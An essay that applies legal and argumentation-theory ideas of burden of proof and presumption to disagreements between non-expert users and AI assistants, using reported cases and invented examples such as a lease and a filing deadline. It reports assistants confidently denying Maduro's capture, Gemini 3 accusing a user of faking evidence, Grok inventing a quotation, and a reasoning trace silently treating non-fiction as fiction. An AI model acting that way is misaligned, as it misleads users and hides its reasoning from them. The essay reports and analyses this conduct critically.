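# The burden of proof in everyday disputes between non-expert users and AI

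## Everyday disputes with an AI assistant

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim once someone doubts it. If the party with this duty fails to meet it, others may set the claim aside. Courts assign the duty by rule, but nobody has written such rules for people's arguments with AI assistants. Here, "assistants" means conversational AI systems open to the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with any search tools they come with. A dispute is an exchange in which the user and the assistant hold incompatible views and at least one of them has said so. The user is usually a non-expert on the point at issue, meaning they cannot judge it from their own training, as when a surgeon asks about a boiler.

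### Two denials and a lease

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that U.S. forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later Brian Barrett, executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and flatly denied both the invasion and the capture. It suggested that sensational headlines or social media misinformation might have confused Barrett, or that he might have mistaken sanctions and rhetoric for military action. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that the premise of his question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Barrett consulted the cognitive scientist Marcus that day. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus notes that Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake, and that reputable outlets already had the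 story when Barrett asked.

Two days later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University put the same question to ChatGPT, which this time searched the web and answered correctly. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (CJR, 2026), the Center's analysis, argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so old training data cannot be the whole explanation. It attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. The retest supports the first point better than the second, because a hurried patch would also explain the correct answer on 5 January. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after Barrett and found that OpenAI had apparently already patched the problem. The evidence about Perplexity is more direct. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center's interpretation is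 that this led the system to use less computation on the answer and perhaps to fall back on stale data.

The other, odder denial came from Google's Gemini 3 model, released on 18 November 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had early access and could not get the model to accept that the year was 2025. His account appears in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a long review of the model. When he supplied articles and images, the replies called them fakes, accused him of making them with generative AI, and listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. His expertise in AI did not help him much until he noticed that he had left the Google Search tool switched off. With search on, the model looked up the date and conceded. Karpathy thinks he may have had an earlier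 version with outdated instructions, so the episode is weak evidence of how often ordinary users met this behaviour. It does show that an assistant can reject good evidence even when a user patiently supplies it.

In both of these cases the user was right. Often the user is wrong, as in this invented example. Marta wants to leave her flat and asks an assistant to draft a letter giving one month's notice. The assistant replies that her notice period is two months, because the standard agreement on the letting agency's website has a two-month clause. Marta objects that she signed the lease herself and it was one month. She is remembering the lease on her previous flat. The signed copy in her kitchen drawer requires two months' notice, and if she moves out on the date in her letter she will owe a month's rent she has not budgeted for. Neither party has looked at the signed copy. Marta could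 check it in five minutes, but the assistant can't see it unless she photographs it. The assistant's evidence is decent but indirect, since landlords sometimes alter a standard agreement.

### Cutoffs and searches

An AI assistant's language model is trained on text that stops at a certain date, called the training cutoff or knowledge cutoff. Anthropic warns in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may have no information about anything later. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024, about fifteen months before the raid. Newer models are released with cutoffs closer to the present. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. But the gap still grows after release for as long as people use the model.

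A model working only from its training data has very little with which to tell a true report of a later event from a hoax. Text written before September 2024 contains neither a real event of January 2026 nor an invented one, and the seizure of a head of state is the sort of thing people invent, so the model has some reason to doubt both stories. Such suspicion is sometimes justified. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* established that many of the photographs of Maduro under guard that circulated after the raid were forgeries, partly by finding the watermark of Google's AI tools in some of them. If a user had sent one of those forgeries to an assistant as evidence of the capture, the assistant would have been right to reject the picture but wrong to treat that as settling whether Maduro had been captured.

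Companies have two ways to close the gap. They can use the standing instructions that precede every conversation to tell the model what it missed. For example, Anthropic suspended access to two Claude models in June 2026 because of U.S. export controls, and the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a notice informing Claude of the suspension and directing it not to deny that it happened. Companies can also let the model search for events that the instructions don't cover.

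Assistants do not search the web for every question. OpenAI's public help page, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, says only that ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information; a user who wants to be sure must select Search from the tools menu. OpenAI's *Web search*, written for developers who build products on its models, says that the model chooses whether to search based on the prompt, and that a developer can restrict it to stored pages. Searching costs money and slows the answer down, as CJR points out, and the companies do not disclose how their systems decide when to search. Because a system makes this decision before it searches, it relies on the old information that the search would have replaced, and a system that has already classed a question as a hoax has less reason to search.

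Even a search may not settle the matter for the model. *Gemini's hypothetical present* reports asking Gemini 3 Pro, in about February 2026, who led the U.S. Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its visible reasoning treated the search results behind the answer as satire or "alternate reality". The same source found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. The review that quotes Karpathy describes a less visible case. The newsletter writer Alice Blair gave Gemini 3 a piece of non-fiction to edit, and its reasoning record treated the piece as fiction set in an imagined 2025, but the edits gave no hint of this. On the definition above, this is not a dispute, since neither party said anything about it, and Blair could contest it only because she happened to open the record.

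An AI assistant can also dispute an event that has been in the news for months. In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, posted on a Microsoft forum on 2 May 2026, Coleman (2026) complained that Microsoft's Copilot still called the capture fake news. Coleman had given it links and screenshots from the *New York Times* and the Defense Department, and then an answer from Claude, but Copilot dismissed them all. About sixteen seconds after the post, an automatic, AI-generated reply advised Coleman to verify surprising claims against primary sources, which Coleman had largely been doing already. The complaint is one person's account, and it leaves open whether Copilot searched at all.

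### Fluent and false

Nothing in the wording of ChatGPT's denial marked it as a guess. A language model builds its answer by producing likely continuations of the text so far. It does this in the same way, and with the same polish, whether or not its training data covered the matter, so a reader cannot judge an answer's truth from its style. Marcus goes further and blames the lack of any stable, revisable model of the world inside such systems. That diagnosis is contested, but the practical point holds either way.

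A model can decline to answer when it does not know, and models differ a good deal in how often they do. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly, the best result at the time. According to figures in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right and declined the rest, or about 41 wrong answers and 6 declined questions in every hundred. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave a wrong answer to only 26% of the questions it did not get right. These models are a year old, but they show that the assistant most likely to be right can also be among the least likely to decline when it does not know.

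Web search has had a mixed effect on these disputes. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, a report by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about the news in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim almost doubled, to 35%. Assistants that had once cited their knowledge cutoff now answered using whatever they found on the web, including planted stories.

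Users can err by accepting an assistant's fluent answer when it is wrong (overreliance), as Barrett would have done had he dropped the Maduro story, or by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance), as Marta did. Checking, which means getting evidence about a claim from something other than the claimant's word, protects against both. Opening the drawer counts as checking, but asking the assistant whether it is sure counts only if the question happens to set off a search.

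Recent tests give mixed evidence on whether a user should worry more about rejecting a chatbot's correct answer or accepting a wrong one. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. A user who believed one of those narratives and argued with the chatbot would usually have been wrong. That same month the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published 39 major errors it had collected over five months from ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. For instance, most of the models it asked mistook an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window for a real photograph.

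The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Full Fact asked its questions just before publishing its own fact checks, when the web had the least information to correct the false claims. It also lists the 39 errors without saying how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. OpenAI and Google both objected that the charity had reached their models through a developer channel that does not reflect ordinary use, and Google added that its consumer site debunked the same claims in a retest. Those objections are fair, but they do not help a user who cannot tell which version is answering.

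### Five kinds of dispute

Disputes differ in what would settle them and in who can get at it. It is useful to separate five kinds.

Disputes about settled public facts, such as whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, are the easiest to resolve because both sides can consult any decent reference work.

Sometimes there are no reliable sources on a recent event yet. After Full Fact published its article on the Ryanair picture, every model that had got it wrong corrected itself. Other errors persisted after the fact check, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A fact that is settled for users may also be too recent for a model to know, depending on its training cutoff. Without search, for example, Gemini 3 did not know what year it was. Full Fact also asked Grok whether the British prime minister had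 banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country. Grok correctly answered no but attributed a false quotation to Mamdani. When asked again after the fact check came out, it dropped the quotation but wrongly denied the settled fact that Mamdani was the mayor.

Disputes about the user's own circumstances often depend on evidence such as a lease, a payslip or what a doctor said. The user has access to this evidence, while the assistant has only what the user passes on and general knowledge of how such things usually go. This doesn't mean the user should automatically win, because someone with access to the evidence can still be wrong, as Marta was.

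Specialist questions in medicine, tax or law are harder because the user may find the right page but not understand it. Nathan Labenz, quoted in the same review as Karpathy, used Gemini 3 to help him understand his son's cancer diagnosis and treatment plan. He praised its willingness to tell him when he was wrong, and he continued to compare its answers with GPT-5-Pro's for advanced reasoning. This counts as checking because the second assistant is a source other than the one that made the claim, but the check is weaker than it looks if both models learned from the same mistaken text.

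Disputes can also be about advice, which no document can fully settle. Whether Marta should move this winter depends partly on facts, such as the notice period and nearby rents, and partly on how much she minds her present flat. An assistant can be wrong about the facts, but it can only disagree with her about the rest. Real conversations mix these kinds of dispute, and Marta's already includes the legal question of whether local law overrides the clause in her lease.

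### Who should check

In practice, companies leave the checking to users. OpenAI tells people to open the cited source, check its date and see whether it supports the answer. *Wired* similarly called ChatGPT's denial "expected behavior" and reminded readers that these systems tend to have outdated information. CJR objects that this makes users responsible for anticipating failures whose causes they can't see or control. It also argues that a company that advertises live search but fails to run it on a plain question about the news has sold a defective product. The objection is strong in the Maduro case but much weaker in Marta's, because no company can look inside her drawer.

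The central question is who should do the checking when a non-expert and an assistant disagree, and what each should believe or do until someone has checked. The second part matters as much as the first because most people will not check most things, and Marta still has to decide whether to send her letter. She could defer to the assistant, trust her memory, or wait. The assistant could repeat its answer with its reasons, ask to see the lease, or write the letter she asked for. Writing the letter would be caving, which means dropping a correct answer because the user objected. Saying that one side bears the burden of proof means saying which of these things it may fairly do without having checked, though the phrase covers more than one kind of duty.

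## What a burden of proof is, and how it moves

Courts have had to keep these duties apart because people lose cases over them. Prakken and Sartor distinguish three burdens in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (2009), and their lecture slides *Burdens of proof and presumptions* (2018) define each by who loses. The burden of persuasion lies on the party who loses the point if all the evidence is in and the two sides balance. The burden of producing evidence lies on the party who loses the point if nobody offers any evidence. The tactical burden lies on the party who would probably lose if the argument stopped where it is. The law assigns the first two, but the parties have to work out the tactical burden themselves by judging who is behind in the argument.

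In a murder trial, the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuading the court can fall on different sides. The prosecution must prove that the accused killed the victim and meant to. It does not have to anticipate every excuse, so an accused who pleads self-defence must first offer some evidence of it, though a little is enough. The prosecution must then persuade the court beyond reasonable doubt that it was not self-defence. If it calls a witness who saw the victim walking away, no rule obliges the accused to answer that witness, but the court may well convict him if he doesn't. In a civil case, by contrast, a woman who says she was insane when she accepted a contract must both produce evidence of it and persuade the court. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the contract stands.

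We can say what support an assistant's answer needs without settling whether a program can owe anybody anything. The first example concerns the burden of persuasion. Dana asks an assistant for a letter saying that a courier stole her parcel. The assistant objects that the tracking page has a photo of the delivery. Dana replies, correctly, that the doorstep in the photo could be anyone's in her street, and there is no further evidence. The accusation should stay out of the letter even though nobody has shown that the courier is honest, which means that Dana had the burden of persuasion.

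The burden of producing evidence is simpler. Sam asks whether the swimming pool opens on the public holiday, and the assistant says no. When he asks where that comes from, the assistant only rewords its answer. Sam may then set the claim aside, even though he has no evidence against it, because the assistant has given him none for it.

The tactical burden can move back and forth during a dispute. For example, an assistant relying on a travel blog tells Lena that entry to a museum costs £12, and she replies that it is free on Sundays. She sends a photo of a poster as evidence, and the burden moves to the assistant because the blog no longer seems sufficient. The assistant then finds the museum's own price list, which has a charge for every day of the week, so the burden moves to Lena. It returns to the assistant when she notices that the list covers only the temporary exhibition.

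People say loosely that "the burden shifts" in exchanges like Lena's. Prakken and Sartor hold that only the tactical burden shifts, because a party who has produced evidence has met the burden of production for good. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*, write instead that the burden of production appears to pass back and forth during a trial. They also doubt that the difference between the burden of production and the tactical burden matters much in ordinary talk, where no judge can throw a point out before a jury hears it. The distinction seems worth keeping for disputes with assistants, because an assistant can give a confident answer without evidence. A user can dismiss such an answer without doing any research, but not once the assistant has cited something.

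Losing also means something different outside court. The American evidence scholar John Wigmore imagined A trying to persuade M to invest in a property while B opposes it. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money, so B wins by default and A bears what Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion. Walton and Macagno use the case to distinguish a global burden, which the question at issue fixes from the start, from local burdens, which arise and end with individual arguments. In their continuation, A cites a town planner who expects prices to rise, B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A adds that many other experts agree. The local burden shifts at each step, but A still has to persuade M throughout. A dispute with an assistant usually has no third party like M who makes the decision. Marta both argues about her notice period and decides whether to send the letter, so she can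 win the argument and still lose the month's rent.

### Doubting a claim and denying it

A user who says "No, it is Monday" has made a claim, and it is fair to ask what supports it, whereas a user who only asks "Are you sure?" has claimed nothing and has nothing to prove. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) uses "dispute" in its strict sense only for exchanges where each side's thesis is the opposite of the other's. When one side merely doubts, he calls the exchange a weakly opposed difference of opinion.

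The fullest rules for such exchanges come from pragma-dialectics, a theory from Amsterdam that treats argument as a joint procedure for testing opinions. In *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, its proponents van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001) hold that critical questions carry no burden of proof, however serious they are, and that the person who made the claim must answer all the relevant ones. But a critic who keeps repeating a question after getting a satisfactory answer is at fault, so there is less obligation to answer the fifth "Are you sure?" than the first.

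Some remarks fall in between. "That's not right" denies that the deadline is Friday without naming another day. This is a small claim, and any good evidence against Friday will support it. "Are you sure it isn't Monday?" is harder to classify, because it may be honest doubt or a denial phrased as a question. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser consider it a fallacy to present a negative standpoint as mere doubt, because the speaker can then contradict someone without the duty to defend the contradiction.

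The traditional rule is that whoever asserts must prove. It sounds clear until both parties have asserted something. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, shows that people have read it in at least four ways. Literally, it burdens both parties. But some writers take "asserts" to mean "speaks first", others "says something controversial", and others "makes a positive claim rather than a negative one", and on each of these readings only one party has to prove anything. (People have also allocated burdens by asking who can get at the evidence, which is a matter of fairness rather than of who said what.)

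In pragma-dialectics, when two people advance contrary views, each has a burden of proof for their own. Because they can't both go first, *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) adds a "burden of initiative", a duty to defend one's view first. In one example, a speaker mentions that Jan is leaving for Warsaw at ten tomorrow, and the listener replies that as far as he knows the train goes at nine twenty. The listener should start, because a plain piece of information is acceptable until it conflicts with something the two already accept. In another example, the speaker says "You dropped it!" about a vase, and there the accuser should start. On van Eemeren and Houtlosser's account, if you challenge me and I return the challenge, you may not simply return it again; you have to discuss who goes first.

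The rule about order has the odd result that a user disputing with an assistant would nearly always have to defend their position first, because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly give it. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser derive the speaker's advantage from a commitment to say only what the listener can accept, and people can back that commitment with sanctions. It is not obvious that a program is under any such commitment.

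Ordinary people seem to recognise the underlying rule. In *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002), seventy Dutch pupils aged 17 and 18, with no special schooling in argumentation theory, rated the last remark in 32 short written dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Sound replies averaged almost 5.7. The pupils thought it unreasonable for someone to refuse to defend their own view and demand that the other person argue instead. They judged the refusal less harshly when the person had common opinion or the status quo on their side, and they accepted it from someone accused of cheating on a partner. They therefore treated a presumption as something of an excuse. The sample was small, came from one country and judged invented conversations between people, so it is weak evidence of what users expect of software.

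### The case for uneven burdens

Most modern accounts of presumption start from Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. He described a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the presumed view stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, whether or not it is more probable. He found presumptions in favour of the accused, people in possession of property and existing institutions, and against anything contrary to prevailing opinion. One presumption could also defeat another. For example, a reformer who wants to abolish a restriction can argue that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders should show that it is needed. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, object that Whately relies on common sense to determine where a presumption lies and which of two is stronger.

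The philosopher Nicholas Rescher tied presumption to plausibility and to what usually happens. Macagno and Walton (2012), in *Presumptions in Legal Argumentation*, set out his scheme as an inference. A proposition P holds whenever a condition C holds, unless a defeating circumstance D holds too. C holds and D does not, so P stands. In one of their examples, a person who possesses a bicycle is presumed under Dutch law to own it. Marta's assistant was reasoning this way about her lease. The flat came through an agency whose standard agreement has a two-month clause (C), and nobody had produced a signed copy with a different one (D), so the notice period was presumably two months (P). Macagno and Walton see presumptions as tools for cases like this, where there is some evidence for a claim but not enough to prove it.

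Godden and Walton define a presumption as a status that a claim can have, which puts the burden on anyone who would reject the claim at that point in the argument. Successfully rejecting the claim should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite. How much less depends on the presumption's basis, which might be evidence, morality or mere procedure.

Kauffeld (1997), in *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens*, warns against applying legal presumptions too quickly to other arguments, especially arguments about what to do. He starts from what people are doing when they speak. Proposing a plan or accusing someone brings a burden of proof, while merely suggesting something need not. In his view, ordinary presumptions rest on the expectation that people will keep the commitments they openly make, because others would resent it if they didn't. When Gemini 3 told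 Karpathy that he had faked his news articles, it was accusing him, so on this approach it had the burden of proof. It would not have had that burden if it had only said that it could not confirm the articles.

Not everyone thinks the notion is worth having. The Victorian logician Alfred Sidgwick, whom Godden and Walton discuss, objected that nobody in ordinary life has the authority to say what counts as a fair presumption. Someone who demands proof there is only asking for it "as a favour", and if the other person refuses, the claim stays untested and an inquiring listener stays unconvinced. That penalty seems sufficient in a dispute with an assistant, because an unconvinced user can set the answer aside. *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes* (2010) makes the narrower complaint that Whately's rule does not help in everyday disputes where neither side has the status quo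 in its favour. Such disputes are common. In a disagreement over Friday or Monday, for example, neither answer is an existing institution. *Argumentation theory without presumptions* argues that theorists mean such different things by "presumption" because presumptions are a by-product of other principles, such as the ordinary maxims of cooperative conversation.

A more basic worry is that uneven burdens look irrational, because if everyone should believe things in proportion to the evidence, neither side should need less of it. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz et al., 2013) answers this by separating the duty to have evidence from the duty to provide it. If you remark that dinosaurs are extinct, I shouldn't normally ask for your evidence, but if I deny it, you may ask for mine. You still need grounds for your belief, but you don't have to state them, because going over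 what everyone has already seen wastes time. The duty to have evidence never passes to anyone else, and it becomes more demanding as the consequences of being wrong get worse. So an assistant that gives a well-known fact without a source may have done nothing wrong, provided it has evidence for the answer.

On the standard accounts, a person who rejects a presumption must argue against it. Bodlović thinks that what she must do depends on why the claim was presumed true. A cognitive presumption favours the most plausible claim, for instance that the Earth is a globe. Someone who rejects that claim also rejects the textbooks, so her opponent can no longer tell which premises she would accept. She may therefore begin by explaining why she rejects it. If she says that the government fabricated the evidence, she will persuade nobody, but her opponent will learn what he has to argue against. She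 must still produce arguments eventually if she wants to win.

A practical presumption protects the claim that is safest to act on. In Bodlović's example, Mark and Alice would like to go to a party unless John, whom they both detest, is there. They can't find out in time, and they agree that missing a party is less bad than an evening with John, so they presume he will be there. If Alice then says they should go after all, explaining her feelings is not enough, at least on the stricter of the two views Bodlović considers, because Mark already knows what would change her mind. She owes him an argument he can accept, such as evidence that John is still in Spain.

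### Shifting the burden and arguing from ignorance

A speaker improperly shifts the burden of proof by making a claim and then requiring the other person to prove the opposite. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* gives an example in which one speaker says that journalists get more subjective every day. The other asks why, and the first replies that maybe she can explain how they are as objective as they used to be, even though she had only asked a question. A speaker can also evade the burden with phrases like "It is clear that" or "I can assure you", which leave the listener to choose between agreeing and openly distrusting the speaker.

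People can also make the opposite mistake of trying to prove what they could have left to the other side, which, as Walton explains, weakens their position. Whately compared this to an army that leaves a fort it could have held and loses in the open field. Suppose an assistant tells a man, without giving a source, that his pension scheme has closed to new payments. If he starts hunting for documents to show that it is open, he takes on the burden of proof when he could have asked what the claim was based on. He may want to look anyway, since it is his pension, but he does not owe the assistant that proof.

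An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Walton argues that some of these arguments are good, although textbooks list the form as a fallacy. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no sign that Bob is a spy, a commission may tentatively conclude that he isn't one. In another of Walton's cases, a woman says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's, but she has lost the receipt and the owner's books have no entry for the dress. The judge rightly rules for the owner because the customer had the burden of proof. It would have been fallacious for her to argue that she must have left the dress there because the owner couldn't prove otherwise.

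Two things are going on in the dry cleaner's case. The ruling rests on the burden of proof and would be the same if the owner kept no books at all. Whether anyone should *believe* that she never left the dress depends on the books. Probability theory makes this exact. Suppose the owner never records a dress he didn't receive. Then

odds that she left it, given no entry = odds beforehand × chance that he would miss a dress he did receive.

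If the odds start even and he fails to record one dress in twenty, the missing entry lowers them to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. If he fails to record six in ten, the probability falls only from 50% to 37.5%. If the books ended the week before she says she came in, they could not include her dress, so the probability stays at 50%.

"I have no record of it" is therefore good evidence when the record is complete for that sort of thing and up to date, and somebody has checked it. An assistant that opens a court's current list of closing days and does not find next Tuesday on it has a good reason to say the court is open. A model's memory of its training text does not meet these conditions for anything after its cutoff, which is what was wrong with ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture. It also tends not to meet them for small local matters and private documents, whatever their date. A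 web search helps only if the fact would normally be online under the words the assistant searched for.

In another of Walton's cases, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He sensibly treats it as loaded because that is safer, but his ignorance is not evidence that it is loaded.

### The Bayesian objection

The calculation about the dress made no use of burdens of proof. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who have worked out Bayesian accounts of several traditional fallacies, argue roughly that many discussions don't need them either. They argue that a court has to decide, so it matters whether the evidence passes a threshold such as reasonable doubt. In a discussion, people often want only to become more or less confident of something. There is then no threshold to pass, and a burden of proof has no further use once everyone has adjusted their degree of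 belief to the evidence. Walton and Macagno report that Hahn and Oaksford accuse argumentation theory of a "hasty transference" of a legal idea.

They are right about many disputes. If a user and an assistant disagree about the year a film came out and no decision depends on the answer, the user can go from 90% sure to 60% sure and stop there, and assigning either of them the burden of proof would add nothing.

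People need burdens of proof because they often have to act before the evidence is complete. Walton and Macagno cite the legal scholar Ronald Allen, who defended burdens of proof against the accusation that they are shadowy devices for winning on the other side's ignorance. Courts have to decide under uncertainty, so they need a rule for what to do when evidence is missing. Walton says the same of anyone who must choose before they can know the answer.

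This need not trouble a Bayesian, because decision theory already has a rule for the gaps. Suppose a form is due on either Friday or Monday. Let E be the loss from hurrying unnecessarily to file by Friday, and L the loss from waiting until Monday when the form was due on Friday. If the probability of Friday is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *p*L and hurrying has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)E, so it is better to hurry whenever *p* is greater than E/(E + L). If missing the deadline is a hundred times worse than wasting an evening, it is better to hurry whenever Friday is more than about 1% likely, which amounts to a practical presumption that the form is due on Friday.

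The objection therefore works against the view that a burden of proof measures how likely a claim is, but not against treating the burden as a rule of conduct. Few people in an everyday dispute can put figures on *p*, E and L, though most can see that one mistake is much worse than the other. The calculation also applies only to a single choice by one person. The user can use it to decide when to file, but not to decide whether she or the assistant should look something up next.

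### A filing deadline, move by move

In an invented case, Nadia is appealing against her council's decision and has 28 days to send in the form. The council's letter is dated Friday 15 May and reached her on Monday 18 May. She has told the assistant both dates.

| What happens | Burden of persuasion | Burden of producing evidence | Tactical burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant tells her the form is due on Friday 12 June. | Assistant, if anyone doubts it | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
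| 2. Nadia asks whether it is sure. | Assistant, for Friday | Assistant, for Friday | Assistant |
| 3. It cites a summary on the council's website: 28 days from the date on the letter. | Assistant, for Friday | Nobody | Nadia, if she wants to go on doubting |
| 4. Nadia says no, it is Monday 15 June. | Each, for their own day | Nadia, for Monday | Nadia |
| 5. She adds that a clerk told her on the phone that the days run from the letter's arrival. | Each, for their own day | Nobody | Assistant |
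| 6. The assistant replies that it has no record of such a rule. | Each, for their own day | Nobody | Assistant |
| 7. It opens the full appeal rules. They count from the date on the letter, and in April they replaced a version that counted from arrival. | Each, for their own day | Nobody | Nadia |
| 8. Nadia rings the office to check and finds it closed until Monday. | Whoever says it is safe to wait | Nobody | Nadia |

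If the assistant had failed to answer at move 2, Nadia could have disregarded its claim that the form was due on Friday, but she could not have concluded that it was due on Monday. The tactical burden passes to her at move 3, once the assistant has cited the summary, but she has nothing to prove until move 4, when she takes on the burdens of persuasion and production for a new claim. Neither burden has shifted to her from the assistant, which still bears the burden of persuasion for Friday.

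Move 6 is the weak one because the assistant has looked only at a summary. Summaries leave things out, so the lack of any mention of arrival dates hardly counts against the clerk. If the assistant had already read the full current rules and found no mention there, the same sentence would have shifted the burden to Nadia. Move 7 does shift it to her, and also explains how an honest clerk could have made the mistake by remembering the rule as it stood before April.

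By move 8, the question has become what Nadia should do on Friday, though she still can't be certain which day is right. Filing then would take her an evening, and waiting could lose her the appeal, so she should act as if the form is due on Friday until somebody shows that it isn't. This would be true even if Nadia had said Friday and the assistant had said Monday, and the assistant would then have had the burden of showing that she could safely wait.

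## Whether an AI system can owe anyone a proof

In Nadia's dispute over the filing deadline, the assistant had burdens of proof just as a person would. It is less clear that a program can really have one. If a solicitor had made up a rule and told Nadia that the form was due on Friday, she could have demanded an explanation, complained to the solicitor's regulator, sued, and warned her friends. She can demand an explanation from an assistant too, and she will get one within seconds. But the assistant has no licence that a regulator could revoke and no money to pay damages.

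Being answerable means having to give reasons when asked and bearing the consequences of having none. For people the two nearly always go together, but an AI assistant can be asked for reasons without bearing any consequences if it has none. Some of the disagreement about whether a machine can owe anyone a proof arises because one side is thinking of the reasons and the other of the consequences.

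### Assertion as a commitment

The American philosopher Robert Brandom explains assertion in terms of the responsibilities a speaker takes on, and *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) applies his account to AI. On this account, someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it with reasons if challenged, and to accepting what follows from it. If she says that an object is copper all through, she has to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. An assertion can also commit her to acting in certain ways. A two-year-old may announce that the house is on fire but make no move to grab a favourite toy and flee. In Brandom's view, the child doesn't really mean it, because he or she doesn't grasp what the words call for.

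When a speaker commits herself to a claim, her hearer gains the right to refer challenges back to her. Suppose a plumber tells Omar that his boiler needs a new valve. Omar can repeat this to his landlord, and if the landlord asks how he knows, Omar can refer him to the plumber who, by making the claim, took on the job of justifying it. The philosophers Sanford Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler see this right as part of what separates taking someone's word from treating her words as mere evidence.

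The plumber owes this to Omar in particular. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, stresses that duties created by speech are owed to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays has to answer to that friend, and normally to nobody else, if the bank turns out to be shut or she had no good reason for the claim.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot take on such a duty. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

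1. To assert something is to act, and to take responsibility for justifying what one has said.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. An output that is not testimony gives nobody a reason to believe it unless a person vouches for it.
5. The people who might vouch for it often have little ability to verify it.

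The "testimony gap" is the result. Either someone answers for claims they could not have checked, or the outputs are worthless as evidence.

Sparrow and Flenady defend the second step with an argument about remorse and punishment. They say that to hold something responsible, we must be able to imagine it feeling remorse, and that we distinguish remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. We could not tell whether a filing cabinet was sorry. They admit that this argument is controversial, but the larger argument depends only on its conclusion, which they say most writers on AI ethics accept for various reasons. They also mention that ChatGPT can report that red excludes green but cannot stop at a red light. That is a weaker reason, since an assistant that books the train it recommended does act on its own answer.

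The fourth step is the doubtful one. Brandom discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. He concedes that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there, just as she could from a photocell, because the parrot reliably squawks at red things. Sparrow and Flenady liken AI outputs to the squawks and conclude that the outputs in themselves give us no reason for belief. But if the parrot has been right 99 times in 100, its squawk is very good evidence. They would reply that the person who watched the parrot is responsible for drawing the inference. That seems right, but it amounts to the much smaller claim that an output is evidence for people who know how reliable its source is. Non-experts usually don't know how reliable an AI system is. Sam, who asked about the swimming pool, has no idea how often his assistant is right about holiday opening hours.

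The argument does show that a person cannot pass the burden of proof to an AI system. If Omar got his diagnosis of the boiler from an assistant, he has nobody to refer the landlord to. He could suggest that the landlord ask the assistant, but it might well agree with the landlord. Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, say that a person who answers a challenge with "the machine said so" is offering an excuse, not a justification. A justification would have to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable.

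*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on a web forum, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It mainly objects to people posting generated text as their own. When people assert something, they stake some reputation on it, and listeners can cross-examine them and trace the claim back to whoever first made it. In one example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. Generated text mixes its sources together, so a reader can't easily tell whether its claims came from the same person.

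Several commenters thought the essay overclaimed. TsviBT had written that there is no mind behind such text to investigate or correct itself, and one commenter answered that GPT-5 did both when given a hard scientific task, and laid out its steps. TsviBT replied that the claim was about investigations that end in new concepts. Few everyday disputes need new concepts. In Nadia's dispute, for example, she needed someone to open the appeal rules, which the assistant did.

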